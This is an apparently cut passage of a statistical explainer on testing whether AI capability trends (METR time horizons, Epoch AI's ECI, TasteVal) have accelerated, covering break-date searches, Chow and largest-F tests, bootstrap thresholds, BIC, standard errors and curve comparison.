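Starting the window in 2024 gives the fastest trend. On METR's new suite, the time horizon hardly rose between March 2023 and May 2024, from 3.5 minutes to about 5, and then reached 60 minutes by February 2025. A window that opens in May 2024 captures the whole rise without the flat period before it, while earlier windows include the flat period and later ones miss the rise.

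Every window that opens between March 2023 and April 2025 gives a faster trend than the whole record does, so the speed-up is not an artefact of the start date. Its size is much more sensitive to that choice, with doubling times ranging from 90 to 158 days. The last two rows are weak evidence that progress slowed during 2025, because they contain only three and two models respectively, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached almost 12 hours ten weeks after the table ends.

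A sweep across dates is most useful when the analyst reports every result. If the analyst publishes only the steepest line, an ordinary significance test will overstate the evidence for acceleration, because it assumes a single date chosen beforehand.

### Picking one date

Most charts have room for only one recent trend line, so the analyst has to choose where it starts. Using a round calendar year, as in METR's "since 2024", prevents the analyst from tuning the start date to the week. But 1 January has no connection with AI development, and the analyst can still choose the year. METR dealt with this by publishing the results for 2019, 2023 and 2024 together, so readers can see that the 2024 figure is the outlier.

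An analyst can start the recent window at an outside event. Epoch AI starts one of its trend lines in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Since then the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. An event like this is a better starting point than a date chosen by looking at the chart, because it could explain why the pace might change then, and analysts can check whether other measures of capability changed at the same time. However, important events are so common in AI that an analyst who has already seen a bend in the trend can usually find one close to it.

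The comparison with 6 points a year is between two kinds of model, not two periods, so it also isn't a slope ratio. Epoch AI's study of acceleration divided models the same way and found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The study tested this division against a single straight line that started in 2023, so the no-acceleration alternative also covered only a chosen window.

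The first model still affects the slope, even when a well-chosen event sets the start of the window. In Epoch AI's table, o1-mini has 136.6 points, o1 (released in December 2024) has 142.7, and GPT-5 has 150. A line from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14.8 points a year, while a line from o1 to GPT-5 rises by 11.5. The choice of first model matters less over the two years that the trend now covers.

The safest break date is one chosen before the results come in. Anthropic's rule of using the three previous models meets this standard, but its breaks move forward with each record-setting release, so they always fall near the end of the chart, where a single model has the most influence. It would be firmer to keep the break where it is, state in advance which models and which edition of the benchmark count, and wait for new releases.

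Later data distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace. If Anthropic's models stay 5.8 points above the old line after the break at Opus 4.6, the slope ratio given by the formula above falls from 3.6 at Mythos Preview to 2.3 at Mythos 5, four months after the break, and to 1.4 after a year. If the pace had instead doubled at the break, the ratio would still be about 2.

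## How do you test for a change of slope when its date is unknown?

If nobody chose a break date before the results came in, the analyst has to estimate both the date and the change of slope from the same few points. Scatter alone makes almost any short record appear to change slope somewhere. A fair test must therefore compare the observed change with those the same search would find in records whose underlying slope stayed constant.

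### A line with a hinge

The usual model is a straight line with one bend in it:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t-k)$$

Here $t$ is a model's release date, $y$ is its score (on METR's chart, the logarithm of the time horizon) and $k$ is the break date. The last term is zero before $k$ and grows by $c$ per unit of time after it, so the slope changes from $b$ to $b + c$, and the slope ratio is $(b+c)/b$. If $c$ is zero, the equation gives a straight line.

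The last term starts from zero at $k$, so the two pieces always meet and the model cannot fit a jump in level. An analyst can allow a jump by fitting two separate lines, which takes one more parameter.

For any given $k$, this is an ordinary least-squares fit. A computer finds $k$ by trying every candidate date and keeping the one that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals. Epidemiologists call this *joinpoint regression* and use it on records as short as those in AI. For example, *Trends in incidence and mortality of lung cancer and age-period-cohort model analysis* applies it to 11 yearly figures from one Chinese city.

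### The Chow test, for a date fixed in advance

When the date is fixed, the standard test is the one that the economist Gregory Chow described in 1960. The analyst fits the data with and without the break and compares the squared residuals:

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/q}{S_1/(n-p)}$$

$S_0$ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and $S_1$ is the same sum with the break. The break adds $q$ parameters (one for a hinge, two for separate lines), $n$ is the number of AI models, and $p$ is the total number of parameters in the fit with the break. The top of the fraction is the improvement per added parameter, and the bottom is the remaining scatter. If the pace never changed, the added parameters fit only noise, and $F$ is usually near or below 1.

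For example, a single line through the eight METR models from the previous section leaves squared residuals of 9.86, measured in doublings. The table gives the result of putting a hinge at each release date between the first and the last.

| Hinge at the release of | Squared residuals | F | Doubling time before, days | Doubling time after, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4.60 | 5.7 | 270 | 131 |
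| GPT-4, November 2023 | 2.47 | 14.9 | 261 | 113 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1.25 | 34.5 | 251 | 95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5.52 | 3.9 | 213 | 73 |
| o3, April 2025 | 6.78 | 2.3 | 205 | 72 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.51 | 0.8 | 196 | 58 |

With eight points and one extra parameter, $F$ has to exceed 6.6 to be significant at the 5% level. An analyst who chose the date in advance would have found a very clear change at May 2024 but no significant change at March 2023 or February 2025. The steepest recent slope, a doubling every 58 days, has the least evidence behind it because only one model comes after its hinge.

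### Why a search makes the threshold too lenient

The threshold of 6.6 limits false alarms to 5% for a single date chosen without looking at the results. An analyst who tries six dates and reports the best one has six chances of a false alarm. If the six tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance 26% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is between 5% and 26%.

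Testing only the date where the chart seems to bend has the same effect, because you have already searched the dates by eye. Hansen (1992) pointed out that even a date with a famous event can have this problem. Economists believe that the 1974 oil shock slowed growth in many countries, but they believe it because they saw the slowdown afterwards, so a test at 1974 that uses the ordinary threshold is invalid.

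The ordinary theory also fails because standard tests assume that every parameter has a true value when there is no effect. If the slope never changed, the date $k$ has no true value, since every choice of $k$ gives the same straight line.

### The largest F over all dates

In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic at every candidate date and using the largest. As Hansen describes, few people did so for the next three decades because nobody knew how large the maximum tends to be when nothing has changed. Donald Andrews published a general solution, with tables of critical values, in 1993. In large samples, with one coefficient free to change and the first and last 15% of dates excluded, the 5% threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.84 for a single date fixed in advance.

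The test excludes dates near either end because a break there would leave too few points on one side to estimate a slope. The analyst chooses the amount of this *trimming*. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) excludes 10% at each end and still advises caution when the estimated break falls close to the start or end of the record. With few models, it is simpler to require a minimum number of models on each side. A minimum of three would have ruled out the break at Claude Opus 4.6 that gave Anthropic its ratio of 4.28.

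A cruder correction gives a rough answer for the eight METR models. With six candidate dates, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most six times the chance at a single date, however closely the tests are related. Keeping the total below 5% requires an $F$ of about 17.8. The hinge at GPT-4o exceeds this threshold, with a corrected probability of about 1%, but the hinge at the November 2023 version of GPT-4 no longer does. This supports a change of slope, but the eight models are a selection from METR's record, the slope before the hinge depends mainly on GPT-2, and the calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent.

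### Do the published tables apply to a trend over time?

Andrews's 1993 tables don't strictly apply when the explanatory variable is time. They assume a variable that fluctuates around a stable level, such as an interest rate. The first quarter of a record holds about a quarter of the information about the slope for such a variable, but only 1/64 when the variable is time and the models are evenly spaced, because the dates in that quarter are less spread out. The values of $F$ at different dates are therefore related to each other differently, and their maximum has a different distribution. Hansen excluded time trends from his own, similar stability test for this reason.

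*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews several tests designed for a change in the slope of a trend, including one by Perron and Yabu whose critical values are almost the same whether deviations from the trend fade away or accumulate over time. But the critical values for all of these tests are derived for very long records and can be poor approximations for short ones. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's values perform badly when the explanatory variables change slowly or the amount of scatter varies over time. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) reported that Andrews's earlier values for eight changing coefficients were too low, giving false alarms in 8.4% of cases instead of 5% at the usual trimming.

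### Simulating records with no change

A record of a dozen models needs no general table, because a computer can work out the threshold for that particular set of release dates:

1. Fit a single straight line to the real scores and keep the residuals.
2. Build an artificial record with the same release dates, giving each model the line's value plus a randomly drawn residual.
3. Run the whole search on the artificial record, with the same trimming, and note the largest $F$.
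4. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of artificial records whose largest $F$ reaches the real one is the *p-value*.

The artificial records have no change of slope, so any bend the search finds in them is due to chance. They keep the real record's gaps between releases and its outlying first model. The residuals come from a straight line, so they are too large if the real record bends. This does little harm, because $F$ compares two sums of squares and stays the same if all the residuals double. The random draw removes the order of the residuals, which is where a bend shows up, for example as a run of positive residuals, then negative ones, then positive again.

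The result does depend on how the analyst draws the residuals. Drawing them freely treats every model's error as the same kind of accident. If older models scatter more than recent ones, the "wild bootstrap" that O'Reilly and Whelan proposed is a better choice: it leaves each residual at its own date and randomly flips its sign. (A *bootstrap* is any method that judges uncertainty by refitting many artificial data sets built from the real one.)

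Simulating errors as independent draws also sets the threshold too low if neighbouring errors are correlated. Vera-Valdés (2026) tested whether global warming has sped up in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, using monthly temperatures from 1970 to 2025, in which one warm month tends to follow another. He simulated records with a constant warming rate and errors correlated in the same way. The 5% threshold for his test statistic rose from the standard 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6, before any allowance for searching for the date of the change. AI companies often release several models built on the same base, so neighbouring errors in AI trends may also be correlated, but a dozen points are too few to measure how strongly.

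To find out when the acceleration first became detectable, he also repeated the test for every end month from January 1990 to December 2025, which makes 432 overlapping windows. He set the threshold so that even one false alarm across all 432 windows would be rare. By his main test, acceleration became detectable in mid-2023 in one of the five temperature data sets, in late 2023 in another and in mid-2024 in a third, but not yet in the other two. An analyst who reruns a break test after every AI model release and announces the first significant result needs a similar correction.

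A significant result doesn't rule out a smooth upward curve, and neither does a slope ratio above 1. Vera-Valdés proved that on a long enough record of such a curve, a break test will reject the straight line and return a date, even though there was no break on that date. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, including smooth ones, addresses more directly whether the trend broke or curved smoothly.

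### The Bayesian information criterion

Many informal analyses skip significance tests and use the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which scores each model by how closely it fits and adds a penalty for each parameter. For least-squares fits it is

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln(S/n) + m \ln n$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared residuals and $m$ is the number of parameters. The fit with the lowest BIC wins. A more flexible curve always has a smaller $S$, so without a penalty the most complicated curve would always win.

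For the eight METR models, the hinge at GPT-4o lowers the first term by 16.5. The penalty is $\ln 8$, or 2.1, for one extra parameter and 4.2 for two. The reduction exceeds the penalty either way, but whether the hinge adds one parameter or two matters in closer cases. The change of slope $c$ counts as one. If the analyst also searched for $k$, then $k$ was fitted to the data too, and leaving it out of the count would mean applying no penalty for the search.

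Even with $k$ included, BIC is lenient with so few points. With eight models, it selects the hinge whenever $F$ is above 1.5 if the hinge counts as one parameter, or above 3.4 if it counts as two. If the pace never changed and the analyst had fixed the date in advance, BIC would still select the hinge 28% of the time with the first threshold and 12% with the second. Searching across dates raises both rates. BIC also doesn't account for correlated errors, or for other curves the analyst tried and dropped. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which testing for one break after another estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did, but they warn that this procedure can stop too early if applied mechanically.

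A difference in BIC can be combined with prior beliefs, because half of it is roughly the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under one model than under the other. Someone who initially thinks a single line is four times as likely as a broken one would therefore want a BIC difference of more than 2.8 in favour of the break before preferring it.

### A two-piece fit to METR's frontier models

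An analysis on the forum LessWrong fitted lines to the logarithm of the time horizon for METR's record-setting models and compared the fits using BIC. Two connected lines had a better BIC than one, with the faster trend starting around February or March 2024. To check that the result didn't depend on a few models, the author randomly removed 20% of the points and refitted both versions, a few thousand times. The two connected lines remained the better description.

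One reader objected that an extra parameter can always be used to fit the last point exactly, which is true of a hinge placed just before the newest model. The author replied that BIC's penalty is meant to address this. The reader still found BIC an arbitrary way of weighing the two versions, and suggested stating prior odds (four to one, for instance) and updating them with the data. Both have a point, since BIC does penalize added parameters, but the penalty is small with only a dozen or so models.

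Another reader, experienced with such fits, said that the position of a hinge is usually unstable and asked how much it moved when the author removed points. Half of the refits with points removed placed the hinge between late February and early May 2024, with a median in late April. The middle 90% ranged from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024. The later dates cluster just before OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, where the hinge in the eight-model example also falls.

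This spread is narrower than the real uncertainty because each refit keeps 80% of the points, so the refits share most of their data. For a simple average, estimates from such subsets scatter only half as much as estimates from new samples would, and something similar probably holds here.

The date mattered to the author's argument about causes. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, months after the estimated bend, and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster line. But two connected lines can approximate a jump only if the steeper line starts before it, so if reasoning models brought a sudden gain in late 2024, this kind of fit would tend to place the bend too early. The author later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and took the result as good evidence that reasoning was responsible after all.

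### TasteVal: a break with its date re-chosen

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) combines the largest-$F$ test, a simulated threshold and an interval that allows for the unknown date. The benchmark measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks, while a second, fixed model writes and runs the code. Its main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which is the computing time that the best human expert on a task needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the AI model needed. A model with a multiplier of 2 therefore needs half the expert's computing time. GPT-4 has a multiplier of 0.03, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

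They plotted the logarithm of the multiplier against release date for 17 models that they counted as frontier models at release, a looser standard than setting a record. A single line fitted poorly, with the points above it at both ends and below it in the middle. They then split the models at each release date that left at least three on either side, and fitted a separate line to each side. The largest $F$ statistic, 26.5, came from the split at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Among 3,000 simulated datasets with no break, fewer than one in a thousand reached that value.

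The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it, so the later slope is about 4.7 times the earlier one. The 14.0-month estimate is much less certain than the 3.0-month one. It comes from six models spread over two and a half years, and its 95% interval runs from 6.6 to 54 months.

A second measure from the same runs shows that searching for the date can change the conclusion. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated a *performance multiplier*, which compares the final scores of model and expert and ignores how quickly they reached them. The largest $F$ fell on the same date but was only 7.2. With 17 models and a date fixed in advance, that would have given a p-value of about 0.008, which would normally be strong evidence of a break. Their simulation, which repeated the search on every artificial record, gave 0.12. Searching 12 candidate dates could raise 0.008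 to 0.094 at most, so the rest of the difference probably comes from residuals that don't follow the bell curve assumed by the standard $F$ distribution. They kept a single trend for this measure, with a doubling every 14.6 months. Final performance shows no clear sign of the acceleration found in the compute multiplier, but a p-value of 0.12 does not show that its pace stayed constant.

### What the wider interval adds

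The simulation tests for a break. To measure the uncertainty in the new slope, Jaffe and Sherburn used a different bootstrap, which resampled tasks and runs instead of residuals, as METR does for its intervals. For each of 1,000 draws, they recalculated every model's multiplier, searched again for the best break date, and fitted the slope after it. The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

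When they held the break at 11 December 2025 in every draw, the interval narrowed to 2.3 to 4.8 months. That interval reflects the uncertainty in the recent pace only if the date of the change is certain. But they had found the date in the same data, and a slightly different set of tasks would often have given a different one. When they let the date vary, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the draws, at GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and at Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5 in most of the rest.

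Re-choosing the break date widens the interval almost entirely on the fast side, from 2.5–5.2 doublings per year to 2.4–7.1. A likely reason is that GPT-5.2 scored higher (0.28) than GPT-5.4 (0.21). When the break moves to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 joins the earlier group, so the recent line starts lower and climbs more steeply. Re-choosing the date therefore hardly weakens the case for a speed-up, but it makes the new pace much less certain.

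Like METR's intervals, neither of these accounts for the choice of models. As a partial check, Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the two newest models. The median doubling time rose to 3.0 months, from 2.7 in the main bootstrap, and the share of draws with a significant break fell to 82%. That share was at least 91% in each of their other variations.

A level jump might also have contributed. Opus 4.5 scored 0.12, and GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored more than twice that. Two separate lines can fit such a jump without changing either slope. When Jaffe and Sherburn required the lines to meet, as in the hinge equation, the median doubling time after the break fell to 2.5 months, so the fast recent slope appears whether or not the fit allows a jump at the break.

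They also replaced the release date with the model's ECI score on the horizontal axis. If the multiplier had grown faster only because general capability was rising faster, this chart would show a straight line. But it bends at the same model ($F$ = 14.5, p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterward.

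## How much can a few dozen models show?

Epoch AI has scored about 230 models released since the start of 2023, but its two latest trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, use only 23 of them. The other best-known recent slopes are also fitted to few data points.

| Record | Frontier models in the fit | Models behind the recent slope | Recent slope |
|---|---|---|---|
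| METR, January 2026 | 14 | 9 (since 2024) | one doubling in 89 days |
| Epoch AI's ECI, September 2026 | 23 | 13 (reasoning models) | 14 points a year |
| TasteVal, October 2026 | 17 | 11 (from GPT-5.2) | one doubling in 3.0 months |
| Anthropic's AECI, April 2026 | 9 | 1 (after Opus 4.6) | 67 points a year |

METR ran 11 state-of-the-art models on its new suite. Two are the GPT-4 versions from 2023, which leaves nine for the since-2024 slope. The whole-record fit uses all 11 plus three older models.

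Slopes based on so few models can shift a lot when the analysis changes. For example, METR first estimated a doubling time of 104 days from the 2024 models alone, or 3.5 doublings a year. The revised paper by Kwa and colleagues changed this to 143 days, or 2.6 doublings a year, while the estimate from the full record hardly changed.

### The standard error of a slope

The *standard error* of a slope is the typical distance between the fitted slope and the true one. If each model's score is the trend plus an independent random error, it is

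$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

The sum in the denominator measures the spread in release dates. In the numerator, $s$ measures the scatter around the line, calculated by dividing the sum of squared residuals by $n-2$ and taking the square root. The divisor, called the *degrees of freedom*, is $n-2$ because a line can always pass exactly through two points, so only the other $n-2$ contain information about scatter.

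A longer window reduces the standard error in two ways. The average squared distance from the mean date grows with the square of the window's length, and at a constant release rate, the number of models grows in proportion to the length. The sum of squared distances therefore grows roughly with the cube of the length. Halving the window divides this sum by eight and multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Doubling the number of models in the same window divides the error by only 1.4.

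Suppose models typically scatter around the trend by half a doubling, so a typical horizon is off by a factor of 1.4. This is realistic, since the eight METR models from the earlier examples scatter by almost exactly that much around the line with a hinge at GPT-4o.

| | 14 models over two years | 4 models over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in dates, years squared | 5.38 | 0.139 |
| Standard error, doublings a year | 0.22 | 1.34 |
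| Degrees of freedom | 12 | 2 |
| 95% interval, doublings a year | ± 0.5 | ± 5.8 |

The interval widens even more than the standard error because four models also give a poor estimate of the scatter. A 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors to each side with 12 degrees of freedom, but 4.3 with two.

METR's two slopes, a doubling every 89 days and one every 196 days, equal 4.1 and 1.9 doublings a year. With 14 models over two years, the difference between them is more than ten standard errors, so the two would be easy to distinguish. With four models, it is only 1.7 standard errors. If those four gave a slope of 4.1, the interval would run from −1.7 to 9.9, too wide to tell whether horizons were growing at all.

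METR published no interval for its since-2024 slope, but the five models from 2024 and 2025 used in the earlier examples give a rough one. Their slope is 4.0 doublings a year (standard error 0.41), with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 5.3. Even the low end is well above 1.9 doublings a year. Without GPT-4o, the slope falls to 3.0, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.5, or from one doubling in almost two years to one in 66 days. GPT-4o came out nine months before the next of the five and accounts for 60% of their spread in dates.

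The earlier slope in that example rests on only three models, but it has a smaller standard error, about 0.14 with the same assumed scatter, because the models' release dates span almost five years. The few early models that METR could add with its very short tasks therefore matter a lot.

One early model, GPT-4, matters just as much in Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models, which improve by 14 points a year, with other models, which improve by 6. A least-squares fit to the published scores gives slopes of 14.2 and 6.4, with standard errors of 0.6 and 1.2. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost a year before the next non-reasoning model to set a record. Leaving it out raises the non-reasoning slope to 10.8. The gap between the slopes is still more than four standard errors, but the ratio drops from 2.2 to 1.3. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

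### Related models

The formula assumes independent errors, so it understates the uncertainty when several models have the same strengths or weaknesses. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models behind Epoch AI's recent slope. They include two pairs, o3 (147.1 points) with o3-pro (147.5) and GPT-5 (150.0) with GPT-5 Pro (150.3). The Pro versions use more computing time per answer, so each pair is closer to one model tested twice than to two separate models.

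The *effective sample size* is the number of independent models over the same period that would give the same standard error. Take the 14 models over two years again, and suppose that the errors of neighbouring models have a correlation of 0.5, halving with each further release between them. The true standard error is then 0.32 instead of 0.22, so the effective sample size is about six. A spreadsheet would still give 0.22 or less, because neighbours with similar errors tend to lie closer to the fitted line, which makes $s$ too small.

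A run of unusually strong models from one company makes the slope steeper if it comes at the end of the window, but if it comes in the middle, it raises the line without changing the slope much.

### Errors from shared tasks

Models on METR's chart are also tested on the same tasks, and they tend to succeed on the same ones. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' success across tasks. An easy or hard set of tasks therefore mostly shifts the level of the trend, not its slope, so METR (2026) considers comparisons between models slightly more precise than the error bars on individual models suggest.

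But an error that affects only recent models does change the slope. Early models fail almost all tasks of eight hours or more, so replacing one such task with another barely affects their horizons, but it can change the newest models' horizons a lot. METR's new suite has only 31 tasks that long, and leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, or 0.74 doublings, as described earlier. If the last of 14 models over two years dropped by that much, the slope would fall by 0.14 doublings a year, compared with 1.3 doublings a year for the last of four models over six months.

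Opus 4.6's horizon is sensitive to easy tasks as well. METR tried counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, which can only improve a model's record. But the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted success curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. No other model's horizon fell substantially. Errors in the estimated human times for long tasks can also change the trend's slope.

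For an index such as the ECI, the shared tests are whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they randomly dropped some benchmarks and refitted everything, repeating this 100 times, 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of benchmarks alone can therefore move the slope across a range about as wide as the first interval.

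Published intervals often cover only one of these sources. Epoch AI bases the interval for each of its two slopes on 500 resampled versions of the index, so the intervals reflect uncertainty in the models' scores. When it predicts the next frontier model's score, it adds the scatter of models around the line. The slope intervals don't include that scatter, so they don't show how much the slopes might have differed if companies had released different models.

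### Keeping only record-setters

A frontier trend includes only models that set a record, so a model whose measured score is too high by chance can be included while an equally good model whose score is too low is left out. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 set the ECI record at 162.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.1 and 161.6 in July. The 90% intervals extend about three points to either side, so either model could be better than Fable 5, but the trend includes neither.

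Adding those two near misses would lower the reasoning slope from 14.2 points a year to 13.5, a drop of slightly more than one standard error. Adding near misses from the whole period would be fairer, and would lower the line in many places but probably change its slope less.

Selecting for upward errors generally raises the level of a frontier trend, but it changes the slope only if the effect grows or shrinks over time. More competition could make it grow. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the better-scoring of two equally good models will look 0.28 doublings too strong on average, and the best-scoring of five will look 0.58 too strong. If the number of serious contenders grew from two to five over two years, this would add 0.15 doublings a year to the slope. That is small compared with METR's gap of 2.3, but it is most of a standard error in the 14-model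 case.

Selecting only record-setting models can also hide part of an acceleration. When true progress is slow, lucky errors account for more of the records. Even if capability stood still, the record-setters would form a rising series, because each one has to score higher than the last. An early slow period can therefore look faster than it was. Selection also removes low scores, which makes the points less scattered and the standard error smaller than they should be.

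Epoch AI checked whether its April 2026 results depended on this rule by preparing the data three other ways. One version used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. Another carried the best score forward to every day until a new record, and the last drew a straight line between one record and the next, which prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions. The daily versions contain hundreds of points but no more information than the original records, so using them in the formula above would make the standard error far too small. Epoch AI used them to compare how well different curves predicted later scores.

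### Planting an acceleration in artificial data

Analysts can't tell from a single historical record how often their methods detect a real acceleration or report a false one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) addressed this with artificial data for which the true answer was known. Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capability rose at a steady rate, based on the 0.55 units a year in the real data, until a chosen date such as the start of 2027, and then rose several times as fast. The difficulty of the simulated benchmarks kept rising at the original rate.

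They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and dropped scores close to 0% or 100%. Their detection method used only the remaining scores to estimate every model's capability. It then picked out the frontier models and fitted two connected lines to their capabilities over time, choosing the break date as part of the fit. If the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a threshold, the method reported an acceleration.

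With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace was detectable within two to three months when all models sped up. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took only slightly less time to detect. Noise mattered much more than the size of the acceleration. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

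The method also produced many false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues concluded that the method can flag possible accelerations for further investigation but needs support from other evidence.

A false-alarm rate of 38% limits how much an alarm should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration. An alarm then raises the probability only to 40%, because steady progress was more likely to begin with, so false alarms outnumber true ones. At the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, an alarm would raise it to 64%.

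The quick detection and the false alarms probably both come from relying on very few frontier models after the break. The 13 reasoning models on the ECI came out 53 days apart on average, so a method that responds within three months would have about two to work with in real data. With so few models, a high slope ratio can easily occur by chance, and the method checks only whether the ratio is large and ignores its standard error. Real data are also harder in one respect, because the artificial models had independent random errors and included no closely related pairs like o3 and o3-pro.

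### The break of April 2024

Applied to the real record from 2023 onwards, the same method put a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had chosen, so the change did not count as a detected acceleration.

That verdict means little by itself. If the pace had exactly doubled, random errors would put the estimated ratio below 2 about half the time, so a ratio of 1.95 is close to what a true doubling would produce. But given the false-alarm rate, a ratio just above 2 would not have been strong evidence either.

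The result also depends somewhat on where the data start. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 benchmark results from before 2023, the ratio fell to 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. They had left these results out of the main analysis because the data include only a handful of models between 2019 and 2023, but they reported both versions because the choice of start date can lead to overfitting.

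They considered their result consistent with METR's, in which the doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75. But METR's seven months covered its whole record, including the recent period, so the ratio of recent to earlier slope would be higher. Epoch AI later found a ratio of 1.85, with a break in the same month, but it used the same index with newer data, so its result is not independent confirmation.

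### When a test finds nothing

The *statistical power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Suppose the earlier pace is known to be 1.9 doublings a year and the true pace has risen to 4.1. With the four models over six months, a test at the 5% level would detect this rise about 17% of the time. The pace would have to rise by more than seven doublings a year for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 14 models over two years, a rise of about 0.7 doublings a year would be enough, if the errors are independent.

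A result that is not significant can therefore mean either that the pace stayed the same or that the data could not have shown a change. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two. If the 14 models gave a slope of exactly 1.9, the interval would run from 1.4 to 2.4, which would rule out a doubling of the pace. If the four models gave the same slope, the interval would run from −3.9 to 7.7, and the pace could still have doubled.

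The same caution applies to METR's statement in January 2026 that the rate it had measured over 2025 was consistent with historical trends. For the four 2025 models in the earlier example, the interval of 0.5 to 5.5 doublings a year includes the historical rate of 1.9. It also includes 4.1, so those models are just as consistent with a pace more than twice as fast.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it studied, but warned that this measure covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era. The slope for that earlier period will stay uncertain however many models come out later, which makes a break hard to detect.

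A test also can't find a break outside its data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the time-horizon results, fitted four curves to the models on METR's new suite: a straight line, two curves that can bend upwards and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Its good fit doesn't show that the pace never changed, because the new suite's data begin roughly where the trend bends. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well, but the reanalysis did not fit a line with a break.

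## Did progress bend, jump or curve upwards?

A bend, a level jump and an upward curve can look alike for a year or two, but they lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index has been gaining 6 points a year. It might bend to a steady 14 points a year, jump 5 points overnight and then continue at 6 a year, or curve upwards as its pace rises by 4 points a year every year. The table gives the total gain since the change.

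| Years since the change | No change | Bend | Jump | Upward curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 42 | 23 | 36 |
| 6 | 36 | 84 | 41 | 108 |

After one year the bend and the jump are 3 points apart, about the margin of error on a recent model's ECI score. After six years the bend has gained twice as much as the jump, and the curve, which started slowest, is ahead of both.

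### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared these shapes on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI estimated the mathematics index from results on individual questions in sets such as FrontierMath and the mock AIME. It used the same kind of S-curve as for the ECI and anchored the index to the same two models.

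It then fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from slowest to fastest growth. Time $t$ is in years since the first model.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | can jump, change slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | a straight line or one with a single break, chosen by BIC | constant, or constant on each side of the break |
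| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | rises, but only slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | rises at a rate set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

On METR's measure, all five smooth curves from the log-augmented line down mean superexponential growth.

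To compare the curves, Epoch AI used *cross-validation*, which scores each one on data left out of the fit, so extra parameters bring no automatic advantage. Its version has an expanding window, which imitates the position of someone making a forecast at the time:

1. Take only the models released up to a starting date, such as June 2024 for the ECI or January 2024 for METR's measure. This gives each curve at least four or five points.
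2. Fit every curve to those models.
3. Compare each curve's predictions with the models from the next six months. Square the errors, average them and take the square root.
4. Add the next model to the fit and repeat until the data run out.
5. Average each curve's errors over all the rounds. The curve with the lowest average wins.

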